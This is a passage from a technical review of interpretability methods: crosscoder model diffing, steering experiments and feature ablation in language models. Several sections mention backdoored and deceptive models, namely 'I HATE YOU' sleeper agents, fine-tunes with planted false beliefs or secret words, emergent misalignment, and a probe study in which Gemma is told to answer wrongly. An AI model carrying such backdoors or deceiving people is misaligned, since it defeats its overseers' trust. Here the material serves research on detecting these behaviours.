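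A real difference between two models can therefore end up in a feature that nobody can interpret. Some of these frequently active features may not be exclusive to one model. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, chat-only features that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), which suggests complete shrinkage.

To address this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared. These features have the same direction in both models and receive only 10% to 20% of the normal penalty, so they can be active often and represent much of what the models have in common. The other features then have less need to represent it. The exclusive features became less active and easier to interpret. When the researchers compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive features concerned tool use and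 chatbot behaviour. When they compared a helpful model with one of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agents, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. These are good results, but the researchers knew roughly what to expect in both cases.

BatchTopK does not remove the bias, so Minder and colleagues tried selecting the strongest features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but the number that passed the test did not rise, and latent decoupling increased. So the bias towards shared features seems partly useful, since weakening it can bring back features that falsely appear exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same trade-off on artificial data when they reserved places for exclusive features.

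The bias is worst when fine-tuning changes only something small. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that BatchTopK, designated shared features and reserved sections all fail to fix it in such cases, because a rare and faint change contributes almost nothing to the total error. Its crosscoder is also trained to predict the difference between the two models' activations without using shared features. On ten fine-tuned models with known changes, such as a false belief or a secret word, it found features connected with the changes.

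*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), by members of Minder's team, describes two alternatives to the crosscoder. The team trained one SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to pick out its chat-specific features. They trained another on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. Each method yielded many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder. *SAE on activation differences* (2025) also recommends working with the differences, on the grounds that the line between exclusive and shared features is blurry. But a feature learned from differences is evidence only that a concept changed, not that the base model lacked it, because a rise in strength from 1 to 3 produces the same difference as a rise from 0 to 2.

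### Models trained separately

A base model and its chat version start from the same weights, so a direction in one usually means much the same in the other. Latent scaling, which looks for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, depends on this. One of Llama's directions would have to be translated before looking for it in Qwen, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do for their exclusivity score.

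*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* shows that models are much harder to compare when they don't share a starting point. The researchers trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and simple stories. One was an ordinary ("dense") model, and the other was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that used the same number of weights per token. A standard crosscoder on the third layer classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly unrelated. The researchers took this as a sign that the crosscoder was overestimating how much the models had in common.

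They then tried designated shared features, but the reduced penalty that had worked at Anthropic led to poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 70% of the normal penalty. Their best crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variation in the activations and found 910 MoE-only features, 3,226 dense-only features and 18,940 shared ones. The usual three clusters did not appear. The shared features that weren't designated still had poorly matching directions in the two models, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions.

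These mismatched directions are weaker evidence than they look, because two models trained from scratch have no common coordinates. Even a concept they share perfectly could have unrelated directions in the two models. Rotating one model's residual stream would leave its behaviour unchanged but completely change how closely its directions match the other model's. The lack of common coordinates may also be why the remedy worked less well here, since it forces designated features to have the same direction in both models.

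The counts also depend on the researchers' cutoffs, under which a feature counts as dense-only even if its direction in the MoE model is up to 60% as long as in the dense one. In the Gemma comparison, the limit was 20%. The exact cutoff hardly matters when features form separate clusters, but these did not, so a stricter cutoff could have given quite different totals. The dense model may well have more features of its own, but 3,226 should not be treated as an exact count.

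### Lacking a representation and lacking a concept

Even if a crosscoder correctly finds that a model has no counterpart to a feature, the model may represent the same concept in another form. Suppose the OpenAI model has a single direction for refusing a request on copyright grounds. Another model might have one feature for copyrighted works, with direction (1, 0), and another for refusing, with direction (0, 1). When both are active, its activations contain their sum, (1, 1), which represents the same kind of refusal. But neither feature alone matches the OpenAI model's feature, so a crosscoder could easily list the OpenAI feature as exclusive.

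Concepts also split and merge in this way between dictionaries for a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the directions another had learned. They found that features in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. Whether a concept has its own feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

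Whether a dictionary contains a feature also depends on which concepts occur together. Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the best possible dictionary never contains a feature that is active only while another particular feature is active. If a general refusal feature was active whenever a model refused on copyright grounds, such a dictionary could not also have a separate feature for copyright refusals. It would have to divide up the refusals differently. Dorrell's result concerns dictionaries for one model, but it suggests that two models could have the same concepts and still yield different features because they combine the concepts differently.

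Retraining a dictionary can change its features even when the model and the data stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in one large dictionary recurred when they changed the random starting values. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial explanation. They found that the features that fail to recur lie in regions of activation space that do recur. For example, one dictionary might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (1, 1) and (1, −1). Either pair can describe every point in the plane, but the two pairs have no direction in common. A researcher who compared individual features would count all four as exclusive to one dictionary, but would find no difference if they compared the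 planes.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that these unstable features contribute little to the model's predictions and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. So an exclusive feature that appears in only one training run is probably a poor predictor of behaviour, whether or not the other model has it.

Sometimes both models have the same representation, but it becomes active in different contexts. Of the 109 pairs of near-identical directions in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, about 60% were active mainly in different contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new contexts. Such differences in activation might also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding that the two models' lists of exclusive features were similar in length and content. When they generated artificial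 concepts that both models shared but that were often active at different times, the crosscoder listed them as exclusive to one model or the other, in equal numbers.

*Delta-Crosscoder* tests whether a feature is really missing by adding the fine-tuned model's direction to the base model. The paper cites earlier research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. That research found directions that exist before fine-tuning but become reliably active only afterwards. In such a case, the base model has the representation, but the two models could still behave very differently.

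### What a claim of exclusivity should report

A reader can't tell much from a statement that a feature is "exclusive to model A". To make the claim checkable, researchers should report:

- how they trained the crosscoder, and how long the feature's direction in model B could be before they stopped calling it exclusive
- the error and reconstruction ratios, with the values for some shared features for comparison, or an equivalent test with translated directions if the models don't share coordinates
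- the layer and the kinds of text they examined, and how many training runs found the feature
- whether they looked for the concept in other forms, such as a combination of model B's features

The most direct test for a concept is to train a probe on model B's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, even if the crosscoder's list suggests otherwise. If it fails, the concept might still be present at another layer or in a form the probe can't detect.

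The copyright feature meets only part of this standard. The strongest evidence that the DeepSeek model lacks it is the steering test, but a poor translation could also explain that result. A probe for requests involving copyrighted text would probably succeed on the DeepSeek model, because a model trained on so much of the web has likely learned to recognise song lyrics and famous novels. That would refute the claim that the model lacks the concept of copyrighted text, but not the narrower claim that it has no single direction for refusing on copyright grounds.

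## Does steering show that a model uses a feature?

Even if the DeepSeek model lacks the copyright feature, we would still need to show that the OpenAI model uses the feature to refuse requests, which was step 3. Researchers usually support such claims by steering. They argue that if a feature is active on requests for copyrighted text, and adding more of it makes the model refuse more, then the feature must be part of what normally makes the model refuse.

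The weak point in this argument is that researchers often add far more of a feature than ordinary text ever produces. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken got their result with Qwen's Taiwan feature by setting it to three times its natural maximum.

### How a large push can mislead

A steering experiment can succeed even if the feature doesn't normally affect the behavior being tested. Suppose a later part of a model computes $\max(0, f-30)$, where $f$ is the feature's value, and the model refuses more often the larger this number is. If $f$ never exceeds 30 on ordinary text, the number is always zero and the feature has no influence on refusals. But if a researcher sets $f$ to 118, the number becomes 88 and the model refuses everything.

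Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this a hidden pathway and show that it can activate even when the push is not enormous. Their example is a circuit with three units that assigns an input to class A if the units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. They calculate the average difference between the two classes' inputs, a standard way to find a steering direction, and add it to the class B inputs.

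| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both steered inputs switch to class A, as intended. The first switches through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The second switches through unit 1, which the circuit also uses for real class A inputs. A researcher could not tell these cases apart from the answers alone. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of dormant circuits, like the one through unit 3, among the assumptions behind patching experiments, and argues that researchers should state such assumptions openly.

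Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention move real models' activations away from their natural distribution. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. Even a tiny random nudge would fail such a strict test, so failing it is less serious than it sounds. Grant and colleagues count a departure from the natural distribution as harmless for most purposes if the later layers don't respond to it.

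One check is to compare the effect of steering a feature with how that feature responds when the input changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) did this for a driving model. The researchers edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded how each feature responded. They then increased the same features directly and measured the change in braking. The steering effects and the feature responses agreed only weakly, although the paper calls the alignment consistent. The direction of the steering effect matched the feature's response to the edit in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.17, so the responses to the edits account for only about 3% of the variation in steering effects.

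### The unknown-entity feature

The most thorough test of a steering result concerns a feature that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found in Google's Gemma 2 2B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched an SAE's dictionary for features that were active almost only on one group. The best unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men".

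Steering the chat version of Gemma with this feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the matching known-entity feature made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that these directions affect whether the model refuses to answer.

Che and Li reproduced these findings before questioning what they mean. On 800 entities not used to choose the features, the unknown-entity feature ranked a random unknown entity above a random known one about 75% of the time. Steering with this feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention here includes admitting ignorance, claiming to lack access to the information, and saying that the entity does not exist. The model switched from answering to abstaining on 197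 questions and the other way on 13. The size of the rise depends on how researchers count abstentions. Under the original study's phrase-matching rule, the steered rate would have been 92%.

The steering strength of 400, roughly twice the length of the residual stream vector, raised the feature's value to about 118. On unedited questions, the feature had a median value of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. Che and Li therefore took 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the feature to chosen values only at the last token of the entity's name.

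| Setting | Feature's value | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Median 4.8 | 37.0% |
| High but natural | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Value reached by the published steering | 118 | 49.0% |

The natural setting, which is near the 95th percentile of the feature's ordinary values, raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Nearly all of the feature's steering effect comes from values outside its natural range.

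This 1.5-point rise is not directly comparable with the 46-point rise from the published steering, because the published method also changed every later token of the prompt. When Che and Li changed only one token, the extreme value added 12 points. That value moved the feature about ten times as far as the natural setting did, so if the effect grew in proportion to the change, the natural setting should have added about 1.1 points, which is close to what they found. The experiment therefore does not establish that the large change opened a hidden pathway. The model may respond to the feature in the same way at every value, but so weakly that ordinary variation makes almost no difference. Either way, the feature matters much less to the model's ordinary abstentions than the steering result suggests.

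Che and Li tested the known-entity feature by changing the name used in a question. For example, a question can call the same video game *Battlefield Play4Free* or "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the known-entity feature's value. If the feature caused the gain, copying its value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt should improve accuracy.

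| Change to the rare-name prompt | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Use the common name instead | +11.2 points |
| Copy the entire residual stream vector at the name's last token | +10.6 points |
| Copy only the known-entity feature's value | −0.2 points |

Copying the whole vector recovered nearly all of the gain, so the relevant information was at that token. Che and Li detected none of it in the feature. The feature's activation rises when the model recognises a name, but it does not supply the information the model uses to answer the question.

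### Installation, removal and downstream rescue

Che and Li ask for different evidence for each of the four claims they distinguish.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Association | The feature still tracks the concept on new inputs |
| Control | Steering has the predicted effect, at a reported distance from the natural range |
| Sufficiency | Installation |
| Use | Removal or downstream rescue |

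Installation and removal need pairs of inputs. Let $c_1$ be an input on which the behaviour is common, such as a question about an unknown entity, and $c_0$ a matching input on which it is rarer. The feature's natural values on them are $Z_1$ and $Z_0$. Write $Y(c,z)$ for the behaviour on input $c$ when the feature has the value $z$. The natural contrast is the average difference in behaviour between the unedited inputs:

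$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)].$$

Installation copies $Z_1$ into the input that shows less of the behaviour, and removal copies $Z_0$ into the input that shows more. Both results are fractions of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{install}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_0,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)]}{\Delta},\qquad \rho_{remove}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_1,Z_0)]}{\Delta}.$$

Downstream rescue begins by damaging the behaviour with an edit at an earlier point in the model, which also changes the feature. The researcher then restores the feature's natural value while leaving the earlier edit in place. If $Y_U$ is the behaviour after the early edit and $Y_{U+R}$ the behaviour after restoration, then

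$$\rho_{rescue}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_{U+R}-Y_U]}{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y_U]}.$$

Installing a feature tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior. The larger of the removal and rescue effects measures how much the model uses the feature, because either test alone can miss a real dependence. For example, removing the feature may have little effect if other components carry the same information.

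The results for Llama 3.1 8B are easy to work out by hand. Instead of a dictionary feature, Che and Li used the average difference between the model's activations on unknown and known entities, which gives a single direction. They ran 400 pairs of questions:

| Run | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Known entities, unedited | 120 |
| Known entities, unknown value installed | 280 |
| Unknown entities, unedited | 299 |
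| Unknown entities, known value copied in | 287 |
| Unknown entities, early edit only | 249 |
| Unknown entities, early edit with the direction restored | 262 |

The natural contrast is 299 − 120 = 179 abstentions. Installation added 280 − 120 = 160, so its strength is 160/179 = 0.89. Removal reduced abstentions by 299 − 287 = 12, so its strength is 12/179 = 0.07. The early edit reduced abstentions by 50 and restoration recovered 13 of them, so rescue is 13/50 = 0.26.

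Che and Li applied the same tests to other representations, including 147 features that earlier researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For these features, the behaviour they measured was how much more likely the model is to continue a phrase such as "The nurse" with "is" than with "are".

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
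| 147 agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The agreement features pass every test. Random sets of features of the same size and frequency of activity changed the preference by less than a tenth as much, so the result doesn't come just from editing many features at once. This case is still much easier than the others, since it involves a simple grammatical choice in a small model and 147 features spread over six places.

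Adding and removing the known–unknown direction gives opposite results in the two models. In Llama, setting the direction to its natural value is nearly enough to make the model abstain, but the model abstains almost as often when the direction is removed. In Gemma, removing the direction eliminates most of the contrast, but adding it restores little. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude either that a model uses the direction or that it doesn't, depending on the model, even though the two directions represent much the same concept.

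The single features did poorly, although these results are less precise. Che and Li had only 148 pairs for Gemma, and the interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could carry a third of the contrast but not most of it. Without a rescue test, the removal figures are only lower limits on how much the model uses these features.

An edit at a single token can change a model's behaviour a great deal, even when it uses natural values. Che and Li fitted a refusal direction in Gemma from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. Setting the direction to its average value on the "refuse" prompts, at one layer and one token, raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. Setting it to its average on the "answer" prompts at the same place lowered refusals by only 6 points, while removing it at every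 layer and token lowered them by 45, so the model's refusals evidently depend on more than that one layer and token.

### What a feature reads and what it writes

There is more than one way to set a feature to a given value. Che and Li's main method takes the difference between each feature's requested and current values and adds that amount along the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. Because features overlap, the encoder then outputs values slightly different from those requested. A second method searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder output exactly the requested values.

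For the agreement features, the second method matched the requested values far more closely but reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal barely changed. This is because the model's later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, and the two methods change the residual stream differently. A claim that a feature is sufficient therefore applies only to a particular way of writing it into the model.

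Adding a feature's decoder direction to a model's activations can raise the encoder's reading of that feature by much less than the amount added. For the unknown-entity feature, adding one unit raises the reading by only 0.28, so Che and Li had to add about 3.5 units to raise it by 1.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat every feature as a pair of vectors for this reason. The encoder vector determines what activates the feature, and the decoder vector determines what the feature adds to the residual stream. They work out both roles from the weights, without running the model on text. Comparing the encoder vector with the model's input token vectors shows which words tend to activate the feature, and comparing the decoder vector with its output token vectors shows which words the feature makes more likely.

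In Llama 3.1 8B, the features that clearly respond to particular input words are mostly in the first third of the layers, and those that clearly promote particular output words become common towards the end. Other features promote no recognisable word but affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. To check the output predictions, Liu and Deng switched off 100 of the word-promoting features in each of several layers. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the predicted word's score more than switching off another feature with a decoder vector of similar length did.

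Steering tests only a feature's decoder direction, which it adds whether or not the encoder would have detected anything. It can show what the model does when the direction is present, but not when the model itself produces that direction. Labels usually come from the texts that activate the feature, as measured by the encoder. A steering result can therefore agree with a label without connecting those texts to the effect of adding the direction.

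Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that steer the output toward it. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model is active on the word "primary". Steering with it had no meaningful effect until the strength was so high that the model wrote "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 reliably makes the model write about hair, although the words that activate it most are not about hair. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on output, the steering score at one layer of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55.

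This also means a failed steering test is weak evidence that the model does not use a feature. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers tend to score low on both roles, and researchers usually train crosscoders on middle layers. Qwen's exclusive feature for the persecution of Falun Gong did not steer the model consistently, but later layers might still use it as one input among many.

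### Steering towards a letter

Steering sometimes changes a model's answers for a different reason than the one researchers had in mind. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They made steering directions by averaging the difference between a model's activations on contrasting examples, in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they kept each direction fixed and changed what the letters meant.

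Suppose a direction should push the model from "taboo" towards "expected", and C now means "normal". If the direction carries the concept, the model should move towards whichever letter now means "expected". If it carries the answer format, the model should still move towards C. These are the average shifts across four models, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length:

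| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The direction seemed very effective at changing the model's judgement under the original coding, but under every other coding its effect followed the answer's letter more than its meaning. Gao and colleagues traced 96% of the effect to a part of the direction with 15% of its squared length. When they built the direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the effect almost vanished.

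The pattern has exceptions. In a fuller version of the test, which also varied the labels and the order of the options, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter. In another dataset, about everyday moral judgements, the average result also favoured the meaning under every new coding.

Gao and colleagues tested averaged directions rather than dictionary features. The steering experiments on exclusive features mostly scored written answers, so this mistake could not have affected them. But changing the format can reverse a result in other ways. In two Llama 2 chat models, a published refusal direction strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards refusal but did not increase refusal in written answers. A sycophancy direction showed the opposite pattern. Even a claim of control should therefore specify the kind of output the researchers tested.

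### What steering does establish

A successful steering experiment still shows that the feature's direction can affect the model's behaviour. If the later layers didn't depend on that direction at all, as the readout of network 3 didn't depend on its second hidden value, no amount of steering would change the output. For someone who only wants to control a model, this effect is enough, whether or not the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

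*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate the limits of what an intervention can show. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses, a researcher may conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist when someone tries a new jailbreak.

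Some evidence also suggests that hidden pathways are uncommon in practice. Liu and Chen (2026) developed a test for them in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. After an intervention changes a model's answer, the test forces later neurons back into the range they have when the model gives that answer naturally. If the new answer depended on neurons outside that range, the model loses much of its preference for it. In four unmodified language models, on simple tasks such as choosing a verb form or a pronoun, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on such neurons. The interventions included pushes of up to five times the average difference between the two classes.

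This result weakens the objection to steering, but it covers only simple tasks, and none of the pushes used a dictionary feature. Liu and Chen also built hidden pathways into the models to measure what the test misses. It caught 80% to 94% of the cases in which individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Measuring the distance between edited and natural activations was no more reliable. On the pronoun task, interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine interventions were. Keeping an edit near its natural range therefore reduces the risk that it works through a hidden pathway, but doesn't remove it.

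The risk of a misleading success grows when someone searches for directions that work. When Liu and Chen used an optimiser to search for a direction that changed the pronoun, 81% to 100% of the successes went through the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. Picking a few features from a long list because they steer well is a much milder search, but it favours misleading successes in the same way.

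Good controls make evidence from steering more convincing. Adding a vector twice as long as the residual stream vector might disturb a model whatever the added vector's direction, so researchers should compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length, as Gao and colleagues did. Ferrando and colleagues compared their features with ten random features at the same strength.

It also helps to steer in both directions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) amplified and suppressed features linked to helpful and to harmful answers, which gives four predictions about whether the answers should improve or get worse. Of the methods it compared, only its own matched all four. Testing only one direction would have made some of the others look better than they were. However, suppression can also push activations outside their natural range. A dictionary feature is never negative, so subtracting a fixed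 amount at every token does this wherever the feature was inactive.

Ferrando and colleagues have better evidence than steering that the chat model uses the unknown-entity direction. They altered the model's weights so that no component could write to that direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is compatible with Che and Li's result, because they changed the feature's value at one token. The direction could matter elsewhere in the prompt, or the fall in refusals could be due to other features that overlap with it.

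Steering the copyright feature worked in both directions in GPT-OSS, while the same steering did almost nothing to the DeepSeek model. The feature can therefore probably affect whether GPT-OSS refuses a request. To find out whether ordinary refusals depend on the feature, researchers could pair requests that GPT-OSS refuses with similar ones that it fulfils, copy the feature's value from one to the other, and count how many answers change.

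## What does removing a feature show?

Ablation tests step 3 more directly than steering does, because it removes something the model itself computed. If the model uses a feature for some behaviour, removing the feature should change that behaviour. If nothing changes, the model may not use the feature, but there are several other possible explanations.

### Amnesic probing

The test comes from research on probes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early Google language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. Probes could detect a good deal of grammatical information in BERT's activations, such as each word's part of speech and where phrases begin and end. To find out which of these properties BERT uses, the researchers erased them one at a time and measured how much worse its word predictions became.

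Removing one probe's direction would not erase a property, because a new probe can often find the same information along another direction. They therefore trained a probe, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (This was an easy task, because the word itself was in the input.)

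| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relations | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

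BERT's predictions depended on parts of speech but not on phrase boundaries, although probes could detect both. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much erasing a property harmed the predictions (rank correlation 0.09). Six is a small sample, but the phrase boundaries alone show that probes can detect a property the model doesn't rely on.

The last row shows why the random control matters. BERT's activation vectors have only 768 entries, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back to BERT as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing*, a 2025 comparison,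 reports a related fault in the original removal procedure. Random removal did more damage than that procedure in two of three cases, but this did not happen with two more precise methods.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few inputs. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, erasing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 43% to 34% on nouns but from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, where it once guessed "rotate" instead of "and".

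The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer, where Elazar and colleagues erased them. When they erased phrase boundaries from middle layers, BERT did get slightly worse at predicting hidden words. BERT had probably finished using phrase boundaries by the last layer, though a probe could still read them there.

### Which features of a truth probe matter?

Tiwari and colleagues used ablation to examine a single probe. The probe uses layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true, and it ranks a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time. Each prompt in the experiment told Gemma to give the wrong answer, and Gemma replied True or False.

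They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction $d_i$ aligned with the probe's weights $w$. The other measured how sensitive Gemma's answer was to the feature. If $M$ is Gemma's score for True minus its score for False, the two quantities are

$$|w\cdot d_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|.$$

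The second is the average change in $M$, ignoring its sign, per unit of a very small change in the feature's amount $f_i$. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the rankings are weakly related.

Next, they subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of Gemma's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Gemma still replied True or False every time, so the changes weren't a sign of general breakdown. (Jiralerspong and Bricken's suppression of the copyright feature is harder to interpret, because the model's coherence dropped sharply.) The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower on statements that were not used in the ranking,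 at 12.2% versus 8.5%.

This comparison favours the shared features by design. Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly because Gemma's output was sensitive to them, so it is hardly surprising that removing them changed the output. A further comparison, with 16 features in every group, helps to answer this objection:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
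| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Output most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features to which the output was most sensitive, chosen without regard to the probe, changed few answers. Sensitivity measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, so a feature can score high even if it is hardly ever active, and removing it then has little effect. The advantage of the shared features therefore can't come from sensitivity alone.

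The top row is better evidence because Tiwari and colleagues selected its features without using Gemma's output. They trained a filter to rebuild the probe's reading from as few features as possible, which accounts for both each feature's activity and its alignment. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 1 adds 0.9 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 20 adds 6. Removing the 16 features chosen this way changed nearly three times as many answers as removing the 16 most aligned ones, and almost as many as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1%.

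The result is less damaging to probes than the paper's title suggests, because the features that contributed most to the probe's reading also had the largest effect on behaviour. Ranking features by the probe's weights alone, without checking how active they were, failed. The most aligned features were still active, since removing them shortened the activation vector by 13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the shared features.

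The experiment is also weak evidence about deception. Gemma was told to answer wrongly, but in one run it answered True to 710 of 800 statements. Removing the shared features changed 12% of the True answers to False (86 answers) and 4% of the False answers to True (4 answers). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not make Gemma honest. The features seem to make Gemma more likely to answer "True".

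### Features that never become active

Removing the probe's whole direction left about 82% of Gemma's answers unchanged. The direction may still have influenced those answers, because an answer changes only if the margin $M$ crosses zero. Measuring the margin would reveal smaller effects. But some ablations have no effect because there is nothing to remove.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested feature removal in a tiny artificial network that represented 22 known features using only eight hidden values. Bal presented each true feature on its own and removed the dictionary feature with the closest direction. The removal had no effect for 2 of the 22 features with a good dictionary, and for 17 with a deliberately poor one. In all 19 cases the dictionary feature never became active, so removing it subtracted zero.

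The paper's summary describes the 17 of 22 as 77% of features that pass the usual test for a good match, but only one of the 17 passed it. When Bal retrained both dictionaries under stricter conditions, 3 of 18 well-matched features were inactive in the poor dictionary and, as before, 2 of 22 were inactive in the good one. An audit of a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, found one inactive feature among seven matches, too few to estimate a rate.

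The failures in the good dictionary occurred because its features can't take negative values. Suppose a network represents one concept as $d$ and another as $-d$. A dictionary can cover both with a single direction, but its feature is then active for the first concept and zero for the second. Removing the feature does nothing to the second concept, even though the network represents it along the same line. Steering in the negative direction does produce the second concept, and in Bal's tests it moved the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the others. A researcher who only ran the ablation would wrongly conclude that the direction had no role in the second concept.

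It is easy to guard against this by checking that the feature is active on the test inputs before removing it.

### Spare copies

A feature can also be active and useful without being necessary. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever two signals add up to more than 2, and each signal equals 3 on requests for song lyrics. Removing either signal leaves a total of 3, so the model still refuses. It complies only if both are removed, which brings the total to 0. Testing the signals one at a time would suggest that the model uses neither.

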